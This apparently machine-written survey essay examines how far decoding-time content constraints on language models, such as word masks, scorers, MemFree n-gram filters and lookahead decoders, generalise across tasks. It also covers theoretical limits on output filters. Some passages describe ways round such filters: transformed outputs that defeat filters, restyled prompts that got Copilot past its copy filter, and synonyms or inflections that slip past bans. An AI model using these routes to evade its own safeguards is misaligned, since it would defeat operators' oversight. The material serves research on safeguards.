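# How far decoding-time content constraints for language models generalise across tasks and constraint types

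## What decoding-time content constraints are and what generalising means

A decoding-time content constraint is a rule about what a language model's text may contain, enforced by software as the model generates, without changing the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training). The rule may forbid content, such as insults, home addresses or long passages from a copyrighted novel, or require something, such as a given keyword or a length of at most ten words. Decoding is the step that turns the model's numerical output into text, so a safeguard at this step can act before a forbidden phrase is complete. Researchers have tested most such safeguards on toxic language and a handful of other tasks. Whether those results generalise to other rules depends on how the safeguards work and on which of several meanings of "generalise" is intended.

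### From prefix to text

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. The text so far, including the user's prompt, is the prefix. For each prefix the model computes a number, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function named softmax converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

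Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which flattens the distribution when it is higher and sharpens it when it is lower. Software then picks one token, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again, repeating until the model produces a special end token. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from all the text before it.

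The simplest rule for picking a token is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that greedy decoding can miss a very likely word that follows an unlikely one. Beam search reduces this risk by extending several partial texts (the beams) at once and keeping those with the highest total probability. Both rules tend to produce repetitive prose, and the usual remedy is sampling, which draws tokens at random, weighted by their probabilities. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling draws from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to p, so the pool grows with the number of plausible continuations.

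Top-k and top-p sampling set the probability of some tokens to zero and rescale the rest. The simplest content constraints do the same, but they exclude tokens that are forbidden rather than improbable.

A safeguard can also step in later in the cycle, by examining the candidate tokens or beams and throwing some out. Or it can look ahead. Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *DeAL*, treat generation as a search through possible texts. Their decoder takes the most probable candidates at each step, writes a provisional continuation of each one (32 tokens in their keyword and length tests), and picks the candidate with the highest value of

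log P(text so far) + λ · h(text so far plus continuation)

where h is a score for how well the text meets the objective and λ sets its weight. They added the lookahead because many rules are hard to judge on a fragment. Four words into an answer, nobody can tell whether it will end up harmless and under ten words long.

### Four families of safeguard

The simplest family of methods blocks listed words or passages by masking any token that would complete one, which sets that token's probability to zero. A second family reweights tokens with a scorer, a trained model that estimates how likely a prefix or token is to satisfy the constraint. In a third family, the language model generates candidate text and a checker accepts or rejects it. The last family keeps the output close to that of a safe model, a second language model trained to lack or avoid the unwanted content.

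Suppose the prefix is "My new neighbour is a" and only three tokens can follow, the third of which is an insult. A mask removes the insult. A scorer instead estimates the chance that the text will stay inoffensive after each token, say 0.95, 0.80 and 0.05. The software then multiplies each token's probability by that estimate and rescales the results to sum to 1.

| Next token | Model alone | After a mask | After a scorer |
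|---|---|---|---|
| teacher | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.655 |
| bit | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.331 |
| moron | 0.20 | 0 | 0.014 |

The word "bit" is harmless, but it could lead to "a bit of a moron", so a good scorer lowers its probability slightly, while a mask on single words leaves it unchanged. A checker would leave the probabilities alone, reject "moron" if it were sampled, and have another token sampled. Adding a safe model alongside would lower the probability of "moron" because the safe model gives that word a very low probability.

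Real systems mix these approaches. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) train a scorer, then remove tokens that score below a threshold and leave the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

The main alternative is retraining, either by fine-tuning on chosen examples or by reinforcement learning from human feedback. This builds the preference into the weights, and generation afterwards runs at normal speed. But Einbinder and colleagues point out that retraining is costly, can reduce the model's general abilities, and has to be repeated whenever the objective or the base model changes. Another alternative is to run a classifier over the finished answer, which is easy to add to any model. The classifier can block a bad answer but can't write a better one, so developers who want a usable answer need a further model to rewrite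 it.

Decoding-time methods avoid both problems but slow generation, by amounts that vary widely. *A Framework for Real-time Safeguarding the Text Generation of Large Language Model* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that a medium-sized GPT-2 took 0.98 seconds to generate 50 tokens with GeDi, an earlier scorer-based method, and 0.12 seconds without it. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) reports a scorer with which generation takes about 1.1 times the normal time per token.

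### Method transfer and spillover protection

If the owner of a safeguard that reduces toxic language starts to worry about personal data, such as phone numbers, addresses and medical details, they can run two quite different experiments.

Method transfer means that the same algorithm works on a new constraint once someone has given it new data, examples or rules. To test this on leaks of personal data, a developer could collect examples of text that leaks such data, train a new scorer on them, use it with the same decoding algorithm and measure the leaks. The method has transferred if the leaks fall.

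In the other experiment, the owner leaves the toxicity safeguard unchanged and measures how many phone numbers get past it. If there are fewer than with no safeguard, the safeguard provides spillover protection, meaning that a safeguard fitted to one constraint also reduces violations of another.

Good results in the first experiment are no evidence about the second. After the prefix "Her phone number is", a toxicity scorer has no basis for scoring a refusal above a digit, since neither is rude. If it gives every candidate the same score, the scores cancel in rescaling and the probabilities don't change. A constraint on one kind of violation may still affect another if the two tend to occur together, as when an abusive message also reveals where its target lives, but the size of that effect has to be measured.

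Method transfer helps an operator who already knows which rule is missing and can describe it or find examples of it, but only spillover would help with a harm that nobody thought to list.

Evidence for method transfer is easy to find. Weng and colleagues' system, TRACE, approximates the language model once with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model of token sequences whose possible futures a computer can sum over exactly. Each new attribute then needs only a small classifier with one weight per token. They trained classifiers for the styles of 76 different characters in about three seconds each, using a few hundred samples per character and leaving the decoder unchanged. Because the task was to imitate styles, the result shows how quickly and with how little data the method can be refitted, but not how well it would prevent a leak.

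Huang and colleagues apply one algorithm to a wider range of rules by changing the score h for each. With Falcon-7B-instruct, the share of sentences containing every required keyword rose from 0.62 with a prompt alone to 0.80 with the prompt and the decoder. The share of summaries within ten words rose from 0.16 to 0.73. When a reward model for harmlessness replaced the word count, the share of harmless answers to a set of harmful questions rose from 0.43 to 1.00. Generation was slower with the decoder.

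In the same experiments, guiding the decoder with the reward model for helpfulness reduced the share of harmless answers to harmful questions from 0.43 to 0.20. Guiding it with harmlessness alone reduced the share of helpful answers on another prompt set from 0.33 to 0.23. With both rewards combined, harmlessness returned to 1.00 and helpfulness reached 0.67. These results show that guidance can worsen an objective it was not fitted to. They are weak evidence about spillover between two prohibitions, because helpfulness is not a content constraint and conflicts with harmlessness more directly than privacy conflicts with politeness.

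The closest systematic measurement is of activation steering, a related technique that changes a model's internal states during generation, which in turn changes the token probabilities. *SteeringSafety* (2025) measures how steering one safety-related behaviour alters others, which it calls entanglement. Social behaviours and normative judgment shifted most, by more than 10% on Llama-3.1-8B and about 5% on two other models, while reasoning shifted by less than 2%. Improving one type of bias sometimes worsened another. The pattern depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour, which suggests that spillover is hard to predict from a single test. Decoding-time safeguards act at a different point and may behave differently.

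### Other directions of generalisation

A safeguard can also face new circumstances while its constraint stays the same. New prompts are the most common case. Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, point out that researchers often train a sentiment scorer on film reviews and then apply it to text that continues a news item or a chat, kinds of writing absent from its training data. The proportion of violations may change too. Fewer than 15% of the training examples in the Jigsaw dataset, a large collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, are toxic, and a model deployed in a hostile setting may produce a much higher proportion of toxic text.

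Generalising to new tasks is a separate difficulty. In most tests, the model continues an opening fragment of text. It has less freedom when summarising an article or answering a question, because the output has to be faithful to a source or useful to someone. A constraint that steers the model away from a forbidden word may also steer it away from the correct answer.

Generalisation across languages has had much less attention. *From One to Many* (2024) describes decoding-time techniques as the best trade-off between effectiveness and compute for reducing toxicity in English, but found only one earlier attempt to mitigate toxicity across several languages. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) concluded that methods effective in English routinely do worse in languages with little training data or complex word forms. The survey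 covers retraining as well as decoding, so this finding is not specific to decoding-time constraints. It also warns that current techniques can suppress legitimate dialect and mixed-language speech, which is a form of over-refusal (blocking harmless content).

The last direction of generalisation is to a new base model. Einbinder and colleagues ran their filter on three base models, from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families. Their scorer reads the internal states of the generating model, so each new model requires training another scorer. A list of banned strings is easier to transfer, although the software still has to convert the strings into the new model's tokens.

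### Why the tests cluster on a few tasks

Ashok and Póczos report that methods have mostly been tested on four tasks: including required words, avoiding toxicity, controlling sentiment and keeping to a topic. They assembled a broader testbed partly in response. They attribute the narrow focus to the need for labelled data. Nearly every method needs a function that scores whether a text satisfies the constraint, and for stylistic constraints that function is a classifier trained on labelled examples. Researchers could therefore study constraints that had a labelled dataset, and virtually all work on toxicity used classifiers trained on the Jigsaw comments.

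Researchers used the same resources to measure results. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists the data commonly used to train the classifiers that grade outputs: film, product and restaurant reviews for emotion, news categories for topic, and Jigsaw and RealToxicityPrompts for toxicity. RealToxicityPrompts is a set of 100,000 openings from English web text that a model must continue without becoming toxic. Researchers could also score toxicity with Perspective API, a ready-made online service. Required keywords needed no classifier, since a short program can check whether the words are there. A researcher with a new decoding method could therefore easily train it, test it and compare it with earlier work on these tasks, whereas working on personal data or defamation would have required months of labelling first.

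In 2024, Liang and colleagues asked for more varied tests, including tests of narrative structure and linguistic style. In 2026, Wang and colleagues still listed privacy, bias and copyright among the significant gaps, along with applications in law, finance and healthcare. Some work on privacy and copyright does exist. Wang and colleagues mention in their survey a decoder that adds noise to the logits to limit leaks of private text from retrieved documents, and Dong and colleagues tested their decoder on copyright as well as toxicity.

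Newer papers often replace toxicity with a broad notion of harmlessness, which covers more kinds of harm but makes it harder to judge how well a method generalises across constraint types. Einbinder and colleagues used three general safety datasets and had a Llama model label each answer safe or unsafe. The same model labelled the scorer's training data and graded the final test, so training may have fitted the scorer to that model's particular criteria for safety. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the share of harmless answers rose from 0.76 to 0.935. That single figure combines harms such as insults, dangerous instructions and leaked addresses, so a safeguard could raise it without reducing all of them.

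## Which properties of a constraint matter during generation

A decoder that reliably catches insults may be unable to stop dangerous instructions or a leaked address, mostly because of a few properties of the constraint. A single word can be an insult, but dangerous instructions may run to a page without one objectionable word. A leaked address may be harmless or ruinous depending on who lives there.

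### What makes a rule easy or hard to enforce

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes syntactic constraints, such as a ban on slurs from a given list, from semantic ones, such as a ban on explaining how to commit a crime. Someone can write out the violations of a syntactic, or listed, constraint as strings or patterns, so a short program can check it. A semantic, or meaning-based, constraint depends on what the text conveys, whatever its wording. Checking it requires a trained classifier, another language model or a person to judge the text, all of which make mistakes.

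It also matters when a constraint starts to rule out tokens. *GrammarRL* (2026) notes that masking works for any constraint where software can determine the allowed next tokens from the text so far. A ban on the letter "e" is easy to enforce this way, since each token either contains the letter or doesn't. A demand for exactly 20 words is harder. A program can count the words so far, but the model has to plan for a sensible ending at word 20 long before the count rules anything out, and a mask doesn't help with that planning. *CTGBench*, a set of test prompts by Weng, Weng and Cheng, calls rules of the first kind local and whole-text rules global, and combines the two in hybrids such as a 300-character film review without the letter "e". Five models, prompted with no special decoding, obeyed 60.2% of the local rules on average, 23.7% of the global ones and 14.7% of the hybrids. In one of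 the local failures, Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a sentence in which every word ended in "-ly", and its only error was the word "flows", which a mask could have excluded.

Some violations are also reversible. The decoder in *NeuroLogic Decoding* (2020), which handles logical combinations of required and banned words, tracks this explicitly. A missing required word can still be added, and the requirement then stays met. A ban holds at the start but can be broken at any token, and later tokens can't undo the violation. A count can behave in both ways. If a text must have exactly 20 words, it can still reach that count from 12 words but not from 21.

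A decoder may not be able to tell from part of a sentence whether the whole sentence will break a meaning-based rule. For example, "vaccines cause autism" is false on its own but acceptable if the sentence continues "is a claim that researchers have refuted". A decoder that masks at the first sign of a falsehood would also block the rebuttal. Waiting for the end of the sentence avoids that mistake, but many services display text while the model is still writing, so the user may read the false part before the correction.

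Finally, the text alone may not show whether it violates a constraint. A phone number is a leak if it belongs to a private person but useful information if it belongs to a pizzeria. A paragraph is a copy only if somebody else wrote it earlier. The same word can be an insult from one speaker and a friendly greeting from another, and a list of drug interactions is as useful to a poisoner as to a pharmacist.

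The table sorts eight common constraints by these properties. The entries describe typical cases, and some of them are debatable.

| Constraint | Listed or meaning-based | Where a violation shows | Repairable later? | Outside information needed | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Meaning-based, though slurs can be listed | Within a word or sentence | Sometimes, if the text goes on to condemn a quotation | Speaker, audience, purpose | Ban |
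| Verbatim copying | Listed, given a file of protected texts | After a long enough run of matching words | No | The source and any permission to copy | Ban above a count |
| Copied plot | Meaning-based | Over many paragraphs | Sometimes, if the story diverges | The source work | Ban |
| Personal data | Mixed: number formats can be listed, identities can't | Within a few tokens | No | Whose data it is, who is asking and why | Ban |
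| Insecure code | Mostly meaning-based, though known unsafe commands can be listed | In one line, or only in the finished program | Often, if a later line adds the missing check | How and where the program will run | Ban or requirement |
| False statements | Meaning-based | At the end of the claim | Yes, by a correction | The facts | Ban |
| Forbidden topics | Meaning-based, with keywords as a rough substitute | Within a sentence or two | Rarely | Where the operator draws the boundary | Ban |
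| Length limits | Listed | Too long: at the limit. Too short: at the end | Too short: yes. Too long: no | None | Count |

Copyright has two rows because copying a passage and copying a plot are different problems for a decoder. Software can compare the last 50 generated words with a stored novel and block the next word if it would continue a match. String comparison can't detect a plot retold in new words, so a method's success at preventing copied passages is not evidence that it can prevent copied plots.

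A developer can make a rule easier to enforce by rewriting it as a listed constraint. For example, "don't reveal personal data" might become "print no string of ten digits", which a mask can enforce perfectly. But the new rule also blocks harmless text, such as a pizzeria's phone number, and misses personal data such as a home address.

### True conditioning and the step-by-step mask

Suppose that a perfect judge can decide whether any finished text satisfies the constraint. It is still not obvious which of the acceptable texts the decoder should produce, and how often. The usual answer is to take the model's own distribution over complete texts, drop those that break the rule and rescale the rest. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, write this target for grammatical rules, and the same formula holds for any constraint C:

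p(x | C) = p(x) · 1[x satisfies C] / Σₓ′ p(x′) · 1[x′ satisfies C]

Here x is a complete text, and 1[…] is 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. This target changes the model's probabilities no more than the rule requires. If the model makes one permitted text three times as likely as another, the first is still three times as likely under the target.

A decoder chooses one token at a time, so it needs the same target in a form that applies to a single token y. Bayes' rule gives

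p(y | prefix, C) ∝ p(y | prefix) · Φ(prefix + y)

where Φ is the probability that the model, left to continue without any constraint from the prefix plus y, would end with a text that satisfies C. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, call Φ future validity. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) credits earlier work on grammars with the same quantity, under the name expected future grammaticality. A step-by-step mask uses a crude substitute for Φ: it assigns 1 to every token that the rule still allows and 0 to every other token.

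For example, suppose a model first writes A or B, with probability 0.5 each, and then one more token. The banned token follows A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1.

| Text | Model alone | Step-by-step mask | True conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then the banned token | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| A, then something else | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| B, then the banned token | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| B, then something else | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

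The mask does nothing at the first step, because neither A nor B is forbidden, so the decoder picks A half the time. At the second step, the mask removes the banned token and gives its probability to the alternatives. True conditioning multiplies each first token's probability by the chance that the next token is allowed, which gives 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for A and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for B, or 10% for A after rescaling. Both decoders always obey the ban, but the masked decoder picks A five times as often as true conditioning does, and after A the most likely next token is banned.

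This error can be far larger in longer texts. In an example from Özgü and colleagues, all strings of five binary digits are equally likely under the model, and a rule requires any string beginning with 0 to be all zeros. Seventeen strings satisfy the rule, so 00000 should appear one time in 17, but the mask produces it half the time. With 21 digits, the correct share would be below one in a million, and the mask would still produce the all-zero string half the time.

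The simplest exact method is rejection sampling, in which the model writes complete texts without any constraint and the software discards those that break the rule. In the example with A and B, it discards half the attempts. The expected number of attempts is one divided by the share of acceptable texts, so a rule that the model rarely breaks takes few attempts, but the method is impractical for one it rarely satisfies. Nie and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on sequences of correctly paired brackets and estimated that the model had about a one in ten million chance of producing a valid sequence unaided.

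A mask is provably exact only if Φ, the probability that the finished text will satisfy the constraint, is the same for every allowed token. A ban on one obscure word in a general essay nearly meets this condition, because almost any next token barely changes the risk of using the word. A ban on personal data is far from meeting it when the model can write either "You can reach her at" or "I can't share her details", because the first is much more likely to lead to a violation.

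Nie and colleagues measured the error using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The distance is 0.4 in the example with A and B. It ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 for small sets of valid JSON outputs and reached 0.996 for the brackets. All of these tests used formal languages small enough for a computer to enumerate, so they show how large a mask's error can be but don't measure the usual error from a ban on insults.

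Calculating Φ exactly is infeasible for most rules. Nie and colleagues show that the problem is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, the kind that describe programming languages, even if the language model ignores context. This means it is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known fast method. Content rules add another difficulty, because the sum over possible endings requires checking whether each ending satisfies the rule, and every available way to check is imperfect.

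Decoders therefore estimate Φ, either with a trained scorer or by looking ahead. Φ is easiest to estimate when software already keeps a compact record of what the prefix still permits. Özgü and colleagues use the state of a grammar parser this way. Their method comes four to five times closer to the target than a plain mask, as measured by KL divergence (another way to compare two distributions), and takes at most 1.25 times as long. No parser exists for defamation, so a scorer for a rule against it has to infer the risk from the words.

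### When a mask cannot lower accuracy

A constraint can distort a model's distribution without making its answers worse. Several researchers have reported that models reason less well when a decoder forces their output into a fixed format, and Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) examined in *Constrained Decoding* whether the mask causes this. They distinguish format constraints, which fix the structure of the output; validity constraints, which exclude answers that can't be right, such as a negative number of apples; and reasoning constraints, which restrict the steps leading to the answer.

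Their proof that a mask can't lower accuracy holds the prompt and the model's reasoning fixed and follows the single correct answer token by token. At each step t along that answer, let Zₜ be the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens. The mask divides the probability of the correct token by Zₜ, so the probability of the whole answer becomes

P_mask(correct answer) = P(correct answer) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

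No Zₜ is greater than 1, so the left side can't be smaller than P(correct answer). It is larger if the mask removes a token with nonzero probability at any step. For instance, if a two-token answer has a probability of 0.30, and the mask removes 10% of the probability at the first step and 20% at the second, the answer's probability rises to 0.30 / (0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.42. The proof requires the correct answer to satisfy the constraint.

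The result is consistent with the distortion described above. In the example with A and B, the mask raised the probability of the permitted text beginning with A from 0.05 to 0.50, and of the one beginning with B from 0.45 to 0.50, so accuracy would improve whichever text was correct. But if the correct text began with B, true conditioning would have raised its probability to 0.90.

Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on eleven open models support the proof. With the same prompt and expected format, constrained runs did as well as unconstrained runs or better. Validity constraints helped most consistently. In a task that involved joining the last letters of four names, requiring an answer of exactly four letters raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 53.6% to 71.0%, whereas a format rule alone left it unchanged. Reasoning constraints gave mixed results. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think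 step by step" usually helped, but it reduced Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on competition mathematics by 6.6%.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran a preliminary test aimed at content filtering. They prompted four Qwen models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but the decoder blocked both words and allowed only ten substitutes, including "Favorable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 percentage points, with the largest drop in Qwen3-4B, from 92.6% to 83.4%. They consider the remaining accuracy promising for content filtering because the models could still express the intended answer when the usual label was unavailable.

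Using a synonym to get around a banned word would be a failure for many content bans, because an operator who prohibits a verdict doesn't want the model to deliver it in other words. The test by Nguyen and colleagues also confined the model to a short list of permitted outputs, which is far easier to enforce than a ban on some content in free text. The test shows that models can work around a missing word with a moderate loss of accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues list the narrow range of their validity tests as a limitation.

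The fall in accuracy also shows how a content ban can break the proof's assumption. A format rule normally allows any answer, since the answer field can hold any string, but a content ban deliberately removes some answers, sometimes including the correct one. Answering a doctor's question may require an anatomical term that a toxicity list prohibits, a summary of a court case may have to quote the threat at issue, and a customer may ask for their own address. In such cases, the ban reduces the probability of a correct answer to zero. If 5% of questions need prohibited content and the model used to answer 80% of those correctly, the ban lowers overall accuracy by four percentage points, which gains on the other questions may or may not offset.

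Even format rules can fail in this way. Nguyen and colleagues mention models that wrap a correct JSON answer in a code block. If the graders accept the wrapper but the mask forbids it, the mask excludes answers that would have been marked correct. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) studies the same kind of mismatch between the language a constraint permits and the language the task requires. Where the two matched, constrained decoding helped the small Gemma-2-2B more than the larger Qwen-2.5-32B. Content bans are more prone to mismatch because nobody can list every acceptable answer to check the rule against.

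Open-ended writing has no single correct answer, which is another reason it falls outside the proof. Suppose that readers in the A and B example give every text a quality score of 1, except A followed by a permitted token, which sounds forced and scores 0.2. The unconstrained model then averages 0.96, true conditioning 0.92 and the step-by-step mask 0.60. The mask raises the probability of each permitted text, as the proof shows it must, but lowers average quality because half of its outputs are now the forced texts.

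A ban that applies from the first token can also change the model's reasoning, which the proof assumes does not change. Nguyen and colleagues show that the effect on accuracy then cannot be predicted in general, because the ban may remove good lines of reasoning as well as bad ones.

### Theoretical limits on judging meaning

So far we have assumed a perfect judge of finished texts. Glukhov and colleagues give two negative results on whether such a judge could exist for meaning-based rules.

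Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour belongs to a permitted set, unless that set includes all behaviours or none. A filter that has to judge what generated code will do faces this problem. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but they cite virus detection as evidence that the problem is also hard in practice. The theorem rules out only a method that is right about every program, so tools can still recognise common security flaws while missing others.

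Their second result does cover texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can follow instructions to transform its output, that the user can reverse the transformation, and that a proper filter must treat both versions alike because they have the same content. It also assumes that the filter examines only the output and has no information about which transformations the user can reverse. Any harmless-looking text might then be a transformed harmful one, so a consistent filter has to allow everything or nothing. Glukhov and colleagues add that a filter that checks each answer separately can miss harmful content built up from harmless parts. This problem also applies to listed constraints.

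These assumptions describe a capable model and a determined user. Glukhov and colleagues concede that models may not follow the necessary instructions accurately, although software tools can compensate. Their strict result doesn't cover filters that also examine the prompt, and they leave out methods that read the model's internal states, such as Einbinder and colleagues' scorer. They doubt that such methods could offer guarantees. They think it is still possible to check listed constraints exactly, to restrict the model to a set of approved outputs (though this makes it much less useful), and to use ordinary security measures such as limiting which users and data sources the system trusts.

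Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to reach related conclusions in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They assume the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are problems that take a fixed amount of computing time however many processors work on them. Given this assumption, they prove that for some models, no filter much faster than the model can distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones. They also prove that for every model there is another, about equally fast, and a standard of harm, such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's harmless ones. This holds even for filters that run for longer than the model.

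The proofs show that such models can exist, not that today's models are like this. Ball and colleagues call the behaviour of the model they construct for prompt filters contrived, and the standard of harm in the second theorem is also built for the proof. They defend this approach by pointing to security research, where weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real thefts, including an attack on Ethereum contracts in 2016 that took more than 60 million dollars. They conclude that safety can't come from filters with no access to the model's internals. Some decoding-time safeguards have this access, so the theorems don't apply to them, but that doesn't prove that they work.

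Ball and colleagues also state that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to judge from the output. That covers length limits and much plain abuse, which an ordinary reader recognises immediately. Their example of a hard case is a long business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain kinds of client to cut costs. Such a plan may contain no objectionable phrase, and the harm depends on what happens to the clients after someone carries it out.

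## Blocking listed words and passages

Constraints that list banned words, long passages or patterns are the easiest to check. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) mentions profanity and invented personal data as errors that may be detected by a substring search or a regular expression (a compact description of a set of strings, such as "three digits, a hyphen, then four digits").

Before the model adds a token, the software masks every candidate that would complete a listed word or passage. This is hard to do quickly because the list may have millions of entries and the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens.

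### Matching the list as the text grows

A list of a few hundred words fits in a trie, a tree in which words with the same beginning share a branch. To find those words anywhere in a text, the software also needs to know where to resume when a partial match fails. A finite-state automaton provides this through a fixed set of states and, for each state and possible next character, the state that follows. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) explains that automata and regular expressions describe the same sets of strings. Software can therefore turn any regular expression into an automaton, and only has to keep track of the current state when running it.

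The Aho-Corasick algorithm builds one automaton for a whole list of words, and each state records how much of a listed word the latest characters match. A blog post, *automaton stream processing*, uses this kind of record to censor a model's output as it streams to the screen. If the last four characters could be the start of a banned string, the program holds them back and displays everything before them. The program removes a banned string only after the model has produced it, so this is redaction rather than masking.

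An automaton for banned words stays small, with at most one state per character on the list plus a starting state. Required words need more states. *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* (2026) describes an older form of beam search that merges several word constraints into one automaton and keeps a separate beam for each state. If ten different words must all appear, the automaton has to record which ones have appeared so far, and there are 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations. NCO, a decoder that Jin and Han published in May 2026, avoids this kind of growth by matching strings and regular expressions as the model writes. They tested it on personal data and profanity.

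A list of every ten-token sequence in a large body of text needs a more compact structure, usually a Bloom filter. This is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add an entry, the software passes it through several hash functions, each of which converts a string into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a string, it checks the same positions. A single 0 proves that the string isn't on the list. If every bit is 1, the string is probably on the list, but other entries may have set those bits. A Bloom filter therefore never misses an entry but sometimes raises a false alarm. With m bits, N entries and k hash functions, the false alarm rate is about

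(1 − e^(−kN/m))^k

A Bloom filter with ten bits per entry and seven hash functions has a false-positive rate of about 0.8%, however long the entries are. At that rate, false positives would change about four tokens in a 500-token answer.

### Words split into several tokens

A list of banned words is written as text, but a model generates tokens, and several different tokens or token sequences can produce the same word. For example, the vocabulary may have separate tokens for "hell", "Hell" and "HELL", each with and without a leading space, and the model could also build the word from "he" and "ll". In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, an analysis of instructions to avoid a word, Rana (2026) counts up to eight variants of a single word from capitalisation and leading spaces alone. Masking one of these tokens leaves the others available. Masking the fragment "he" as well would block the word "he"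 and might block "help".

A better method runs the characters of each candidate token through the automaton from its current state and masks the token if they complete a banned word. This catches the word however it is split into tokens, but it doesn't determine where the word ends. After "hell", the text might continue to "hello", so it isn't yet clear whether there is a violation. Blocking "hell" immediately also blocks some harmless words. If the software waits and then masks every token that would end the word, the model has to write "hello" or something similar, which may make no sense in context.

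Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, tested a third option, in which the decoder lets the model finish each word and then compares its stem with those of the forbidden words. If the stem matches one of them, the decoder goes back to the word's first token, masks that token at that position and continues from there. This avoids blocking harmless words that start the same way as forbidden ones, but it requires extra generation, and a service that displays text as it is generated would have to hold back each word until it has been checked.

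Comparing stems is necessary because a model can also produce a banned word in a different form. In *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, Jon, Varis and colleagues (2023) found that prohibited expressions sometimes reappeared with a different inflection in translation from English to Czech, where nouns and verbs have many endings. Training the translation model on stemmed constraints helped only partly. They also note that beam search with only bans amounts to discarding any partial text that would include a listed word, so the search itself does not block unlisted forms.

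### MemFree and near-copies

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, applied a mask to a very long list, the text that the model was trained on. Their decoder, MemFree, works with n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive tokens:

1. Before generation, the software stores n-grams from the training text in a Bloom filter.
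2. When the model proposes a token, the software joins it to the previous n − 1 tokens and looks up the result.
3. If the filter contains that n-gram, the software masks the token and draws another from those that remain.
4. Otherwise, it appends the token and moves on to the next step.

The software only needs to check the n-gram that ends in the new token, because all the earlier ones have already passed.

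For example, suppose n is 4, each word is one token, and the protected text is "the old clock stopped at midnight". The filter then stores three sequences: "the old clock stopped", "old clock stopped at" and "clock stopped at midnight". Suppose the model has written "the old clock" and, for the next word, gives "stopped" a probability of 0.80, "had" 0.15 and "struck" 0.05.

| Text so far | Proposed word | Sequence checked | In the filter? | Result |
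|---|---|---|---|---|
| the old clock | stopped | the old clock stopped | Yes | Masked |
| the old clock | had | the old clock had | No | Written |
| the old clock had | stopped | old clock had stopped | No | Written |
| the old clock had stopped | at | clock had stopped at | No | Written |
| the old clock had stopped at | midnight | had stopped at midnight | No | Written |

The mask prevents the exact copy and raises the probability of "had" to 0.75. The model then writes "the old clock had stopped at midnight", which adds one word to the original. After that word, it can copy up to three more words before the filter can stop it again.

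The filter blocks common phrases if n is small and lets longer copies through if n is large. Ippolito and colleagues used sequences of ten tokens. To save space, they left out sequences that appear only once in the training data, since models are most likely to memorise repeated text. For the Pile, a collection of about 800 gigabytes of text, this reduced the filter from 40.5 to 1.6 gigabytes. The smaller filter guarantees against exact copying only for repeated sequences, so it does not protect a private letter that appears once in the training data.

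MemFree made the output of GPT-Neo models much less similar to the training text where they would otherwise have copied it, and had little effect elsewhere. But some outputs were still close enough that a reader would consider them copies. Small changes in spelling, punctuation, spacing or wording were enough to pass the check, and the models sometimes made such changes without being asked. Ippolito and colleagues found the same weakness in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant whose filter blocked matches of about 150 characters. Plausible changes to a prompt's style were enough to make Copilot reproduce well-known code in a slightly altered form.

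They also found that counting close matches as well as exact ones raised the number of passages that undefended models had memorised by up to a factor of two, though they warn that their similarity measure may count too many or too few. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, later developed a way to estimate the probability of a near-copy with less computation. Reliable estimates by random sampling can take about 100,000 samples per passage, whereas their search gives a lower bound with roughly the computation needed for 20. It found many more extractable passages than exact methods did. Both measurements show how much models can reproduce, but not how many near-copies would get past a particular filter.

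### Personal data with and without a fixed format

A filter for copied text treats a private address the same way as a line from a famous speech. Patterns can target some personal data more directly. *Constrained Decoding for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* describes a decoder that searches a moving window of recent text for email addresses, US social security numbers, IP addresses and payment card numbers, and masks tokens that would extend a match. The paper reports a substantial reduction in leaks on an artificial test set with 14 types of personal data. It also claims a provable guarantee, which can only apply to data that fits the patterns.

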